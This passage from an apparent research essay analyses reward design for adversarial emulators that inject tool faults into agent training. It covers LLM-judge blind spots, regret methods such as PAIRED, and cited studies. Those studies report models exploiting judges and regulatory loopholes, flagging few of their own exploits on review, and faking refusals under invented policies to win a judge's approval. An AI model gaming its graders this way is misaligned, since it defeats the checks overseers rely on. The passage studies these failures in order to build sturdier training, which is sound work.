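| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.0% (92%) | 85.6% (100%) | 65.2% (98%) |

The hand-written user caused more failures with every agent, and also more invalid conversations, though with Gemini the difference was small. A reward for failure alone would favour this user. But invalid conversations can't explain the whole gap in success rates, because those rates count only conversations that passed the judge. The published figures fit two explanations. Either this user is a harder but fair test that StressSim's search missed, or the judge passed conversations it should have rejected.

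Some of the valid cases are borderline. In one, a user who had just booked a restaurant for Sunday asked about a time after 16:45 on Monday. The user meant a train but didn't say so, and GPT-5.4-nano cancelled the booking and made a new one at the restaurant for Monday. A careful agent would have asked what the user meant, so the failure is real, but a stricter judge might have called the question unfair.

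### When cheating pays

Suppose that the agent normally completes 40% of its subtasks against a valid but difficult adversary, which therefore scores −0.4. An invalid fault that stops the agent completely scores 0 if the judge misses it and −5 if the judge catches it. With a probability *d* of being caught, cheating pays if

−5*d* > −0.4,

which means *d* < 8%. (If the judge also penalises some valid faults by mistake, the break-even point rises by the same rate.)

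StressSim's judge did much better than that on a test sample, but it may miss most invalid conversations in use. Two people independently labelled 100 conversations. The first called 43 invalid, and the judge had caught 38 of them (88%). The second called 47 invalid, and the judge had caught 44 (94%). However, Sharma and colleagues chose the sample so that the judge had marked about half of it invalid, whereas in use it marked only about 5% of StressSim's first conversations invalid. Of the 51 sampled conversations that the judge had passed, the first annotator called 5 invalid and the second called 3. If those rates hold in use, the judge catches only about 31% or 46% of invalid conversations, depending on the annotator.

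Even 31% is well above 8%, so random cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. Cheating could still be worthwhile where the judge has a blind spot. Suppose it catches nearly every contradiction but only 2% of cases like fault E, where two tools share a false price. Writing E then reduces the expected reward by 0.1 through penalties, while writing a fair fault reduces it by 0.4 through completed subtasks.

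A larger penalty lowers the break-even point, to 2% at *β* = 20, but has no effect on faults the judge misses. It also leads the adversary to generate milder faults. When Sharma and colleagues raised *β* from 2 to 10 for Kimi-K2.6 on MultiWOZ, the share of valid first conversations rose from 90% to 98%, and the agent's chance of four successes rose from 34% to 42%.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) tested much heavier penalties in a different setting, where models were trained to earn reward under simulated regulations with known loopholes. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first exploit, but the model still found most of the loopholes. Closing each loophole as it appeared led to subtler ones. When asked to review its own strategies, the model flagged only 37% of those that exploited a loophole.

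StressSim's search used only 20 conversations per task and did not update any model's weights. A trained emulator would have far more chances to find a blind spot in the judge.

### How a small leak grows

A filter similarly lets the emulator earn some reward from impossible faults, which should earn none. Suppose an emulator writes 1,000 faults, of which 200 are impossible, and the judge passes 10% of the impossible faults and 90% of the solvable ones. The agent then faces 20 impossible faults and 720 solvable ones, so 2.7% of the faults it faces are impossible. It fails on all of the impossible faults and, say, 30% of the solvable ones. At one point per failure, the emulator earns 20 points from impossible faults and 216 from solvable ones, so 8.5% of its reward comes from impossible faults.

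Whether training enlarges that share depends on how the judge's mistakes are spread. If every impossible fault had the same 10% chance of passing, the average reward would be 0.1 for writing an impossible fault and 0.27 for a solvable one, so training would favour solvable faults. Once the agent improves enough to fail on less than about 11% of the solvable faults that pass, impossible faults would earn the higher average reward.

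Mistakes are rarely spread so evenly. Suppose instead that the judge always passes one kind of impossible fault, which accounts for 20 of the 200, and catches the other 180. That kind always earns a reward of 1, nearly four times as much as a solvable fault. In a rough model, each round of training multiplies every kind's share by its average reward, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The favoured kind grows from 2% of all faults to 8.5% after one round, 26% after two and 56% after three. Real training shifts the shares in the same direction, but more slowly.

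In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which of a judge's mistakes a model exploits first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers fine-tuned the model to write 14 such patterns at different rates. For each pattern, they multiplied how often the model wrote it by how often the judge accepted it. The pattern with the highest product took over first in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the pattern the judge accepted most often did so in only six.

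By analogy, the blind spots to worry about are those the emulator already hits fairly often. Rare ones may stay hidden for a while. Without the fine-tuning, the model wrote these patterns so seldom that no exploitation appeared in 300 training steps. That is less reassuring for faults than for lone braces, because an emulator would write a pair of outages anyway.

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. When honest answers seldom earn a reward, a trick that the judge accepts scores well above the rest of its group and gets a large advantage. An emulator is in the same position once the agent survives most solvable faults, so its incentive to exploit the judge's blind spots should grow as the agent improves. When the researchers blocked a winning pattern with a fixed rule, another replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

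### How reliable judges are

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, reports that 18 judges had balanced accuracies from about 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed grading criteria (guessing scores 50%). Judges err mostly by accepting things they should reject, which is the worse kind of error for a filter meant to exclude impossible faults.

Accuracy measured before training can also overstate how well a judge will do later. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with a judge marking which criteria each answer met. They compared the judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models. Before training, the judge GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria. During training, the share of its newly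 credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, this share did not keep growing, but it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Both judges failed in similar ways. In about a third of the cases, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. The criterion "A permitted route remains and the agent can find it" also has two parts, so a developer would do better to ask about each part separately.

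### Audits, panels and fresh judges

People can check the judge against human labels, provided they use cases it wasn't tuned on. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge tuned on 15 software projects until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. Agreement fell to 51.9% on the full set of 54 projects.

The way auditors choose which faults to check also affects whether they find impossible ones. In the example above, 2.7% of the faults that pass are impossible, so a random audit of 50 has about a 25% chance of finding none. If the auditors instead draw faults in proportion to the reward each one earned the emulator, 8.5% of the draws are impossible, and the chance of finding none in 50 falls to about 1%.

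A panel of judges helps less than one would expect from multiplying their error rates. Three judges that each pass 10% of impossible faults would together pass 0.1% if their mistakes were unrelated. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on school mathematics using its own verdicts as the reward, with no access to the right answers and little room for reasoning. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while about 20% were correct throughout. Zhou then had models from three families judge the wrong answers. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all three would have accepted 24% of these answers before training. They actually accepted 44% before training and 55% after, although two of the three judges had played no part in the training.

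So a judge isn't necessarily safe just because the emulator has never trained against it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same with stronger judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate a large one, then trained models to score well with the small judges. The models learned to exploit judges of every size that gave a score without reasoning first. Against a judge that did reason, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to refuse the request, invent a policy that forbade it and append a note approving the refusal. This also worked on the large judge, even after the researchers added rules against it, and on GPT-4.1 in a separate benchmark, where the model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. An emulator could similarly claim in its outage message that a documented fallback exists, so the judge should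 check any such claim against the stored state.

Outside reviewers are still useful for detecting when a model exploits its judge. *Checking the Checkers* reports that models exploited six of eight biases that researchers planted in judges, after 68 to 478 training steps. An auditing agent without access to the judge flagged all six runs. When such an auditor finds no problem, that is weaker evidence than a flag, because errors that convince one model often convince others.

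The most promising change in Zhou's experiments was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was given. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was told to recompute them. Nobody seems to have tried this on tool faults. The equivalent would be to show the judge only what the agent would see, have it write down the calls it would make and the amount it would refund, and use software to compare that amount with $80. Under fault E, the judge would write $60, so the fault would fail the check.

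### Leaving less to the judge

Code should handle every check it can, leaving the judge to assess only plausibility and meaning. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), which trains one model to set programming problems for another, uses formal proofs of correctness because an exploitable verifier could corrupt the training of both models. Tool faults have no equivalent proof, but code can confirm that a fault changed only the reply, that later replies match the stored state, and that the checker still expects the original answer.

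*A Matter of TASTE* combines the methods when it makes tool tasks harder. Software replays the known solution, a language model compares the instructions with the policy, and an agent attempts the task with the correct calls as hints. The agent gets hints because even a competent agent might fail a valid task if it is hard. A similar check on tool faults would have to omit the hints, because the agent in training won't have them.

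In the earlier example, the judge passes 20 of the 200 impossible faults. A solver without hints can then be added, and a fault kept only if the solver succeeds at least once in eight runs. If a lucky guess succeeds in 1% of runs, about 8% of the 20 would survive, which leaves one or two. Multiplying the two pass rates is more believable here than for a panel of judges, because a false price that convinces a judge will usually lead a solver to pay the wrong amount and fail.

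## Clean runs and success rates as baselines

Solvers and judges both add a second model to the training loop, which takes more compute and introduces its own mistakes. The agent's own runs provide two signals that take less compute, and a developer can base the emulator's reward on either. One is whether the agent can do the same task when nothing is broken, and the other is how often it succeeds when something is.

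### Paying only for lost successes

An emulator whose reward is 1 minus the agent's success rate is also rewarded for failures it did not cause. Suppose the refund agent looks up the wrong order in three runs out of ten but makes no other mistakes, even after a timeout. Fault A, a single timeout, causes no additional failures, but the emulator still receives a reward of 0.3 for it.

*AdvSim2Real* deals with this by comparing each attacked run with a clean run of the same task. It trains a web agent to fill in forms on pages that a frozen language model simulates. An adversary plants misleading notices on those pages, such as an order to click a reset button that the task forbids. A round of the adversary's training goes as follows:

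1. **Screen the tasks.** The agent attempts each task several times with no interference. The adversary trains only on tasks that the agent completes at least half the time.
2. **Save clean runs.** The agent attempts these tasks again, and the software stores the full history at every step. A judge marks each run, and tasks with no success drop out.
3. **Propose an attack.** The adversary sees the goal and the first page. It writes a notice and names the step at which the notice should appear.
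4. **Replay and insert.** The software restores each saved run at that step, including the action the agent was about to take. The simulator then writes the next page with the notice on it.
5. **Continue.** The agent carries on with the steps it had left, and the judge marks the result.
6. **Pay for lost successes.** The adversary's reward is

*R* = (successful clean runs that now fail) / (successful clean runs),

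minus a penalty for repeating similar notices. If four of six saved runs succeeded and three of those four fail after the attack, the reward is 0.75 before the penalty. The two runs that failed without an attack count for nothing.

The agent then trains on a mixture of roughly half new attacks, a quarter attacks from earlier rounds and a quarter clean tasks.

In the refund example, every saved success contains the correct lookup, so the replay cannot repeat the agent's usual mistake. The agent retries after the timeout and pays the $80, and fault A receives no reward.

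### What the web agent learned

On 150 form-filling tasks, the share of runs that the judge accepted rose from 74.89% to 81.33% without attacks, and from 48.07% to 57.48% under attacks from the trained adversaries. Against Kimi-K3, a much stronger model that was not used in the training, the share rose from 23.00% to 30.72%.

Much of this gain came from an earlier stage without attacks, in which another model wrote ordinary tasks to suit the agent's ability. Training on those tasks alone brought the two main figures to 79.33% and 54.34%, and the adversarial stage added the last 2.00 and 3.14 points. A version that skipped the earlier stage still reached 57.04% under attack, so the agent seems to learn some of the same things in both stages.

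None of the experiments compared the reward for lost successes with a plain reward for failure. Each figure comes from repeated tests of a single trained agent, and the researchers tested the adversarially trained agents only in the simulator.

### Why fault C still pays

A clean success shows that the task was solvable before the fault, but not that it is still solvable afterwards. If the software replays a successful refund up to the lookup and then takes both lookups down, the agent can only guess among 100 prices, and 99% of the successes turn into failures. Fault C then earns 0.99, almost the same as under the plain reward for failure. Fault A's reward drops from 0.3 to 0, so the emulator is rewarded even more for choosing C over A.

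*AdvSim2Real* acknowledges that it does not verify whether a task remains feasible after an attack. The software checks that the notice appeared and that the result looks like a web page, but not that the buttons and fields the task needs are still there. The simulator can remove them when it adds a notice, so an attack that happened to erase the submit button would earn the full reward. The damage is limited because the adversary gets only one notice per run and the simulator tends to soften or drop implausible requests, but an emulator that writes every tool reply has no such limit.

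An emulator that chooses when faults occur could also learn to make them unrecoverable by injecting them when the agent is nearly out of steps. A restored run keeps only the steps it had left, so even a single timeout is unrecoverable if it comes when the agent has one call remaining. A developer could prevent this by allowing faults only while enough steps remain to recover from them.

The comparison also counts some of the agent's own errors as effects of the fault, because a language model may act differently each time it continues from the same point. Of 9,449 pairs of clean and attacked test runs, 29.1% went from success to failure and 5.5% from failure to success. If attacks never help, chance alone should produce at least as many lost successes as gained ones, so chance would account for at least 18% of the lost successes. The share may be smaller in training, where both runs have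 the same beginning. Restarting each saved run several times without the fault and subtracting the failures that still occur would remove most of this error.

None of these refinements would lower the reward for fault C. Lowering it would require a comparison with the best result achievable while the fault is in place, and a second agent's return can be used as an estimate of that result.

### Paying most for intermediate success

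A reward can also discourage impossible faults by paying little or nothing for a fault that the agent never survives. If the agent succeeds under a fault with probability *p*, two common formulas are

1 − 2|*p* − ½| and *p*(1 − *p*).

Both are zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and both are highest when it succeeds half the time. *AdvSim2Real* uses the first to reward the model that writes its ordinary tasks, but not to reward the adversary.

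Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, use *p*(1 − *p*) to choose mazes and robot-navigation layouts for training, and call it learnability. They reason that *p* is the chance of a success the agent can learn from and 1 − *p* is the room left for improvement, so the product roughly measures expected improvement. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) explains learnability as the variance of a result that is either 0 or 1, where low variance means the task is too easy or too hard.

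The simulator in GenEnv, by Guo and colleagues, writes tasks for a tool-using agent and earns

*R* = exp(−*β*(*p* − 0.5)²),

where *β* sets how sharply the reward falls away from the target rate of 0.5. This never quite reaches zero, so a filter also drops any batch of tasks whose success rate is more than 0.1 from the target before the simulator trains on it.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* favours harder tasks. One model plants bugs in real code and also learns to repair them. If *s* is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the reward for planting a bug is

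- −1 if the bug fails a set of validity checks,
- −0.8 if *s* is 0 or 1,
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise.

The table compares these with the plain reward for failure. It takes *β* = 10 for illustration and assumes that each bug is valid.

| Success rate | 1 − *p* | 1 − 2\|*p* − ½\| | *p*(1 − *p*) | GenEnv, before its filter | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
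| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.8 |

The bug writer cannot safely aim for a very low success rate, because all eight attempts at such a bug will often fail, and it then receives a penalty of 0.8. Its best target with eight attempts is a success rate of roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

### Hard faults and lucky guesses

The success rate measures how often the agent gets through a fault, but we can't tell from it why the agent succeeds or fails. Applying the first formula to the refund agent shows the effect of this limitation.

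| Fault | Agent's success rate | Reward for failure | 1 − 2\|*p* − ½\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: both lookups down, agent guesses | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| G: payment, then timeout; agent never checks before retrying | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| G: agent checks in 5% of runs | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| A: one timeout; agent retries in 70% of runs | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| D, with no sign of which price is right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

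Fault C's reward has dropped from nearly the highest to nearly the lowest, which is the main advantage of this approach. But as long as the agent always retries immediately, G earns even less than C, although G is fair, recoverable and useful to learn from. The reward then gives the emulator no incentive to generate G, so the agent may never learn from it.

The fault in the last row is a worse problem because the agent has no way to tell which price is right. It will guess correctly half the time however long it trains, so the fault will keep earning the emulator the maximum reward. Rewarding intermediate success therefore encourages the emulator to produce faults that force the agent to guess, as strongly as rewarding failure encourages it to produce faults the agent can't recover from.

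With fault C, the emulator can also make a competent agent succeed about half the time by taking both lookups down in half the runs and leaving them working in the other half. The developer can prevent this by choosing the fault before the runs begin and using the same one in every run of the group. GenEnv has a similar weakness because Guo and colleagues measure the success rate over a batch of different task variations. A batch of two trivial tasks and two impossible ones would have a success rate of 0.5 and earn the full reward.

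The software-repair paper describes similar tricks. A challenger that controls the tests could write one that passes at random. If the developer requires tests to give the same result every time, the challenger could compute the result from the text of the solution, so that each attempted repair gets its own fixed but arbitrary result.

Even without randomness, the challenger could adjust difficulty in only one way. For example, it could set longer and longer multiplications, so that the solver always gets about the same share right and practises nothing else. A tool emulator could likewise add consecutive timeouts until the agent runs out of steps in half its runs.

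Wrong verdicts can also make it look as if an agent passes a task about half the time when it always fails. In one group of *AdvSim2Real*'s test tasks, the agent must choose the cheapest option that meets every condition. In a real browser, the partly trained agents never passed an exact check on these tasks in 60 runs at each stage of training, but the judge accepted between 40% and 58% of their runs on the same tasks in the simulator. The two settings differ in other ways, but a task writer that relied on this judge would earn at least 80% of the maximum reward for such tasks. With tool faults, an exact checker of the shop's accounts avoids this problem.

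### Whether these rewards improve training

GenEnv's results are good, but they concern whole tasks, not faults. A 7-billion-parameter agent improved from an average of 33.0% to 53.6% across five benchmarks. Its success rate on the simulator's tasks started at 13.8% and then settled between about 40% and 60%. The answers the tasks required also grew longer, from an average of 137 tokens to 204 by the sixth round of training, so the higher success rate seems to come from a better agent and not from easier tasks. The increase therefore doesn't show that the reward would lead an emulator away from hopeless faults.

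The full method scored 12.3% higher in validation than a simulator that wrote new tasks but never trained on the agent's results, which supports the difficulty reward itself. However, the evaluation split the multi-turn tasks in two of the benchmarks into single steps or turns, so it provides little evidence about recovering from a failure several calls later.

*SPICE* (2025) trained one model both to write reasoning questions from documents and to answer them, and compared several rewards for writing the questions. A reward of 1 minus the solver's success rate gave an overall score of 40.7. A reward that peaked when half the solver's answers agreed gave 43.6, and one based on the variance of the solver's results gave 44.9. Rewarding intermediate difficulty therefore scored about three to four points higher than rewarding failure.

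Rutherford and colleagues improved agent training without using a trained task writer. Their software generates thousands of random layouts, runs the agent on each and keeps those with the highest learnability. Training on an equal mixture of these and random layouts beat the leading alternatives in four sets of environments. The extra runs took little time because the simulators were very fast. Tool-using language models are much slower, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) notes that measuring an exact success rate takes far more runs than other ways of scoring an environment.

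Self-play on software repair gives the strongest reason to doubt that success-rate rewards help much. Training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The model also beat a version trained on problems that people had written or selected. But it did almost as well when the researchers replaced the success-rate reward with +1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one. They suggest that the bug writer learns too little from a single noisy number about what makes a bug hard.

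The validity checks may explain why the success rate mattered so little. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, and some must fail once the bug is in place. Every file that the bug changes must also contribute to the failure. Restoring the original code is then always a solution, and the solver can work towards it because it sees the tests that the bug writer removed or weakened. A bug that defeats all eight attempts is therefore usually hard but solvable, so the penalty of 0.8 mostly punishes valid bugs. GenEnv has no comparable guarantee, so its success rate also has to screen out impossible tasks. If this explanation is right, an emulator that guarantees a solution would gain less from a success-rate reward than one that doesn't.

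Rewarding intermediate success doesn't ensure that the agent gets tasks it solves only some of the time. In a recorded run of *AdvSim2Real*'s first stage, 178 of the first 300 groups of attempts contained only successes or only failures, so the agent learned nothing from them.

### Changing the weight instead of the reward

*AgentSafeEvo*, the security project by Wang and colleagues, keeps its reward for failure and adjusts how much each task counts. They observe that the attacker's reward can be high even when every run fails in the same way, which leaves the defender nothing to learn from. For task *i*, they take the standard deviation *σᵢ* of the defender's rewards and compute the weight

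*wᵢ* = 1 + *λ*(*σᵢ* − *σ̄*) / max|*σ* − *σ̄*|,

where *σ̄* is the average over tasks written from the same starting point, the maximum is over those tasks, and *λ* sets the strength of the effect. The weight multiplies the advantages of both models.

Suppose an emulator writes four faults, under which the agent succeeds in 0, 2, 4 and 8 of eight runs. If the emulator is rewarded simply for the agent's failures, the first fault gets an advantage of +1.18 and the second +0.51. Weighting with *λ* = 0.5 changes these to about +0.67 and +0.70. The first fault's advantage is now slightly smaller than the second's, but it is still positive, so training still makes that fault more likely. If *λ* is below 1, no weight can be negative, so weighting alone cannot make a positive advantage negative.

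In Wang and colleagues' experiments, weighting lowered the success rate of attacks on one safety benchmark from 22.91% to 17.84% and raised accuracy on ToolHop, a test of multi-step tool use, from 40.07% to 48.04%. Weighting only the attacker's updates or only the defender's lowered attack success further, to between 14% and 16%, but left ToolHop accuracy below 41%. The weights apparently need to act on both models to improve general tool use, though the reason is unclear from the experiment.

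### Raising the noise as the agent improves

A developer can also use clean runs to set the overall level of difficulty, without rewarding an emulator for anything. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen and colleagues start with tools that work and users who are clear. For each kind of noise, they then track the gap

Δ = (success rate in clean runs) − (success rate in disturbed runs).

When the gap falls below 0.05, the software makes that kind of noise more severe and applies it to more runs, up to half of them. If an agent struggles, the noise stays at its current level until the agent catches up.

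Chen and colleagues also compute advantages separately for clean and disturbed runs, which matters when the agent cannot recover from a fault. Suppose four clean runs of the refund task succeed and four runs under fault C fail. If the software pools them, each clean run gets an advantage of +1 and each faulted run gets −1, so training discourages everything the agent did under C, including any sensible actions. With separate groups, all eight advantages are zero.

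On food-delivery tasks under noise, replacing the schedule with a fixed difficulty lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate from 21.5% to 20%, a far smaller drop than disturbing every run had caused.

Under such a schedule, impossible faults would keep the noise from increasing, so they would not multiply. If the agent completes 80% of clean runs and a tenth of disturbed runs are impossible, the gap between the two success rates can't fall below about 0.08, however well the agent handles the rest, and the noise would never increase. At that clean success rate, the schedule could advance only if less than about 6% of disturbed runs were impossible.

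## Regret measured against a second agent

When an agent fails every run under a fault, its success rate doesn't show whether the fault is impossible to handle or the agent just hasn't learned how. The developer can find out by comparing the agent's result with the best result any agent could get under the same fault. The gap between the two is the agent's regret. Under fault C, where both lookups are down, even the best agent can only guess the price, so an emulator rewarded for regret gains almost nothing by writing that fault.

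### What regret rewards

Let *U*(*π*, *θ*) be the expected return of policy *π* in environment *θ*. The regret of *π* there is

Regret(*π*, *θ*) = max over *π′* of *U*(*π′*, *θ*) − *U*(*π*, *θ*).

If a run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, regret is the best achievable success rate minus the agent's own. It is zero both for a task the agent has mastered (1 − 1) and for a task nobody can complete (0 − 0).

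Regret also avoids two mistakes that come from rewarding intermediate success. Under fault G, where the payment goes through before the timeout, an agent that always retries immediately never succeeds, but a careful agent always does, so the regret is 1. In the version of fault D that gives no sign of which price is right, every agent succeeds half the time, so the regret is 0.

As with solvability, the comparison has to use policies that are given only the information the agent has, and the price has to vary between runs. Otherwise the policy "always refund $80" would give fault C a regret close to 1.

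All failed runs also have to score the same. In the earlier example with a penalty of 0.02 per call, an agent that tries six lookups under fault C before escalating scores 0.10 less than one that escalates after a single lookup, so its regret is at least 0.10 on an impossible task. The same effect may explain why the regret-rewarded adversary in Lava World still hid some goals in the lava. An agent that searched the platform for such a goal scored 5 lower than one that jumped into the lava, and that difference counts as regret.

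### How PAIRED estimates regret

Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimated its return with a second agent. They call the agent they want to train the protagonist and the second agent the antagonist. Their method, PAIRED, repeats these steps:

1. The adversary builds an environment.
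2. The protagonist attempts it several times.
3. The antagonist attempts the same environment several times.
4. The software estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's mean return.
5. The adversary and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

The antagonist can't affect the protagonist's score, so it can raise its own reward only by playing well. To be rewarded, the adversary has to build an environment where the antagonist does well and the protagonist does badly. If the adversary builds an impossible environment, both agents fail and it gets no reward.

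With a checker that gives only 0 or 1, PAIRED's rule is nearly the same as an earlier rule, which rewards the emulator for the agent's failures only if a solver succeeds at least once. Under both rules, if the second agent succeeds even once, the emulator earns 1 minus the first agent's success rate. If the second agent never succeeds, the earlier rule gives 0 and PAIRED gives zero or less. Dennis and colleagues removed this difference in their best maze experiments by raising negative estimates to zero, so PAIRED's main addition is an antagonist that keeps learning.

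Two proven guarantees apply if training reaches an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its strategy alone, though training may never reach one. If the adversary and antagonist also can't gain by changing their strategies together, the protagonist has the smallest worst-case regret of any policy. Without that extra condition, the protagonist still does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so the estimated regret can't be above zero at equilibrium, and if any environment had estimated regret above zero, the adversary would choose it.

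### When minimising regret guarantees success

Dennis and colleagues also prove that a policy with the smallest worst-case regret succeeds wherever success is possible, under these conditions:

- Every achievable return is either a success, between *S*min and *S*max, or a failure, between *F*min and *F*max, and every success is higher than every failure.
- The returns within each class differ by less than the gap between the classes, so *S*max − *S*min and *F*max − *F*min are both smaller than *S*min − *F*max.
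- A single policy succeeds in every environment where any policy can succeed.

The proof compares other policies with the one in the last condition, which succeeds wherever success is possible. Let *g* = *S*min − *F*max be the gap between the classes. Where success is impossible, every policy fails, so this policy's return is always in the same class as the best return and less than *g* below it. Its worst-case regret is therefore below *g*. A policy that fails in a solvable environment gets at most *F*max when it could have had at least *S*min, so its regret there is at least *g*, and it can't have the smallest worst-case regret.

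Minimax training has no such guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, successes score from 75 to 100 and failures from −1 to 0. One policy scores 0 in both environments, and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Minimax training selects the first policy, which never succeeds, because its worst score is 0 instead of −1.

Training on random environments can also go wrong. In a second example, one policy scores 75 in all five environments, while each of five others scores 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth. If all five environments are equally likely, the policies that sometimes fail average 80, so training for the highest average selects one of them over the policy that always succeeds.

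A checker that gives only 0 or 1 automatically meets the first two conditions. The third is much harder to meet with tool faults, because the agent may not be able to tell which fault it faces. Suppose fault D has two versions that the agent can't tell apart, one where `get_order` shows the false price and one where `list_orders` does. An agent that trusts `list_orders` succeeds in the first version and fails in the second. No policy succeeds in both, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the emulator can keep earning regret by switching versions. The developer can remove this reward by having the software choose at random which lookup is false, after the emulator has chosen the fault. The best success rate is then 50%, and an agent that guesses has no regret.

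### Mazes and a hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED in mazes where the adversary placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks on a floor of 169 cells. The agent could see only a five-by-five patch. They compared PAIRED with random placement and with minimax training, in which the adversary gains by walling off the goal. Only PAIRED's mazes kept getting longer as the agents improved. Agents trained with minimax and agents trained on random placement could solve mazes of about the same length.

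The researchers then tested the agents on new mazes without further training. All three methods did well on easy layouts, though minimax training did worse than the others on one of them. The table shows success on the two hardest mazes, both designed by people.

| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 50 attempts, ten by each of five trained agents, so 18% is nine successes. PAIRED's advantage is clear, but its agents still failed most of the time.

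In a second experiment, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The limit on these forces rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. Once the limit reached full strength, the minimax adversary kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible, and robots trained against it coped better with changes in mass and friction.

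In one failed design from the maze experiments, the adversary chose the contents of each grid cell in turn. The agents learned to solve paths of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the design the researchers adopted. The researchers suspect that an untrained adversary in this design mostly produced impossible mazes, so neither agent could learn and the regret gave the adversary no information. An emulator that began by breaking every tool could get stuck in the same way. Regret therefore works best when the emulator already writes some recoverable faults, which the developer can ensure with instructions or limits in the software.

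### Learning to fill in web forms

The early work closest to tool use is *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021). Its adversary builds websites from 40 ready-made parts, such as text boxes, menus and rows of products. The agents must fill in the right values and move between pages. When the adversary adds a box for a first name, the software adds a first name to the user's instructions, so the page and the task still match.

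The original PAIRED failed to learn in this setting. The researchers explain that the two agents scored almost the same early in training, so the regret was too small to guide the adversary. Their replacement, Flexible PAIRED, treats whichever agent did better as the antagonist. If the agents' returns are *R*ᴬ and *R*ᴾ, the adversary earns

max(*R*ᴬ, *R*ᴾ) − (*R*ᴬ + *R*ᴾ)/2,

which is half the absolute difference between them. This can't be negative, but it counts luck as regret. If two agents guess between two prices once each, their results differ half the time, and the adversary earns 0.25 on average from a fault that neither can learn to handle.

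Gur and colleagues also added a budget term that encourages the adversary to use more parts when the better agent is succeeding and fewer when it is failing. The full method outperformed training on random websites and training on a fixed schedule of increasing difficulty. Its agents succeeded on more than 80% of the easiest test tasks, which included logging in, booking a flight and entering payment details on sites the agents had not seen.

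In the mazes, though, Dennis and colleagues had found that the same flexible choice of antagonist did worse than a fixed one. Which works better seems to depend on the setting, so a developer would have to test both on tool faults.

*Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, explains why regret may fail to produce a gradual increase in difficulty. Suppose the adversary can't build impossible tasks and the agent gets a fixed reward for success. The best possible return is then the same for every task, so the adversary maximises regret by minimising the agent's chance of success, which it does by making the task longer and longer. An adversary would have the same incentive in an emulator whose software always leaves a working route. The best success rate there is 1, so if the agent succeeds with probability *p*,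 regret is 1 − *p*, the same as the simple reward for failure.

PAIRED avoided this in its mazes by giving a bonus for speed. Reaching the goal after *M* of *T* allowed steps scored 1 − 0.9*M*/*T*, and never reaching it scored 0. With 250 steps allowed, a maze solved in 10 steps scores 0.964 and one solved in 100 steps scores 0.64. If the protagonist fails at both, the adversary gets a higher reward from the easier maze. Impossible mazes still give it no reward, because every failure scores 0 no matter how long it takes. A similar bonus for refunds would lower a successful run's score for each extra call and leave every failed run at 0.

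The 2022 method instead rewards the adversary directly for difficulty. For each part the adversary adds, it gains reward if the best agent succeeds and loses reward if even the best agent does badly. This teaches it to simplify tasks when no agent succeeds, which regret alone can't do because it is zero in that case. With this addition and a small population of agents, Gur and colleagues reached about 90% success on the hardest tasks, four times the rate of the strongest alternative. Their adversary could not build impossible tasks, so the result supports this way of adjusting difficulty but doesn't test whether regret excludes impossible tasks.

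### Applying the method to tool faults

No published system seems to have used PAIRED for ordinary tool faults, so the version described here is adapted from the maze method. The emulator first writes a fault plan, such as "`get_order` is down for the whole run". The software then applies the same plan to eight runs by each agent and varies the price between runs. Because the plan is fixed in advance, the emulator can't break tools for the protagonist and leave them working for the antagonist.

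Suppose the antagonist is a stronger model with the same tools, information and step limit. The table compares three rewards for the emulator, using illustrative success rates.

| | A: one timeout | B: `get_order` down | C: both lookups down |
|---|---|---|---|
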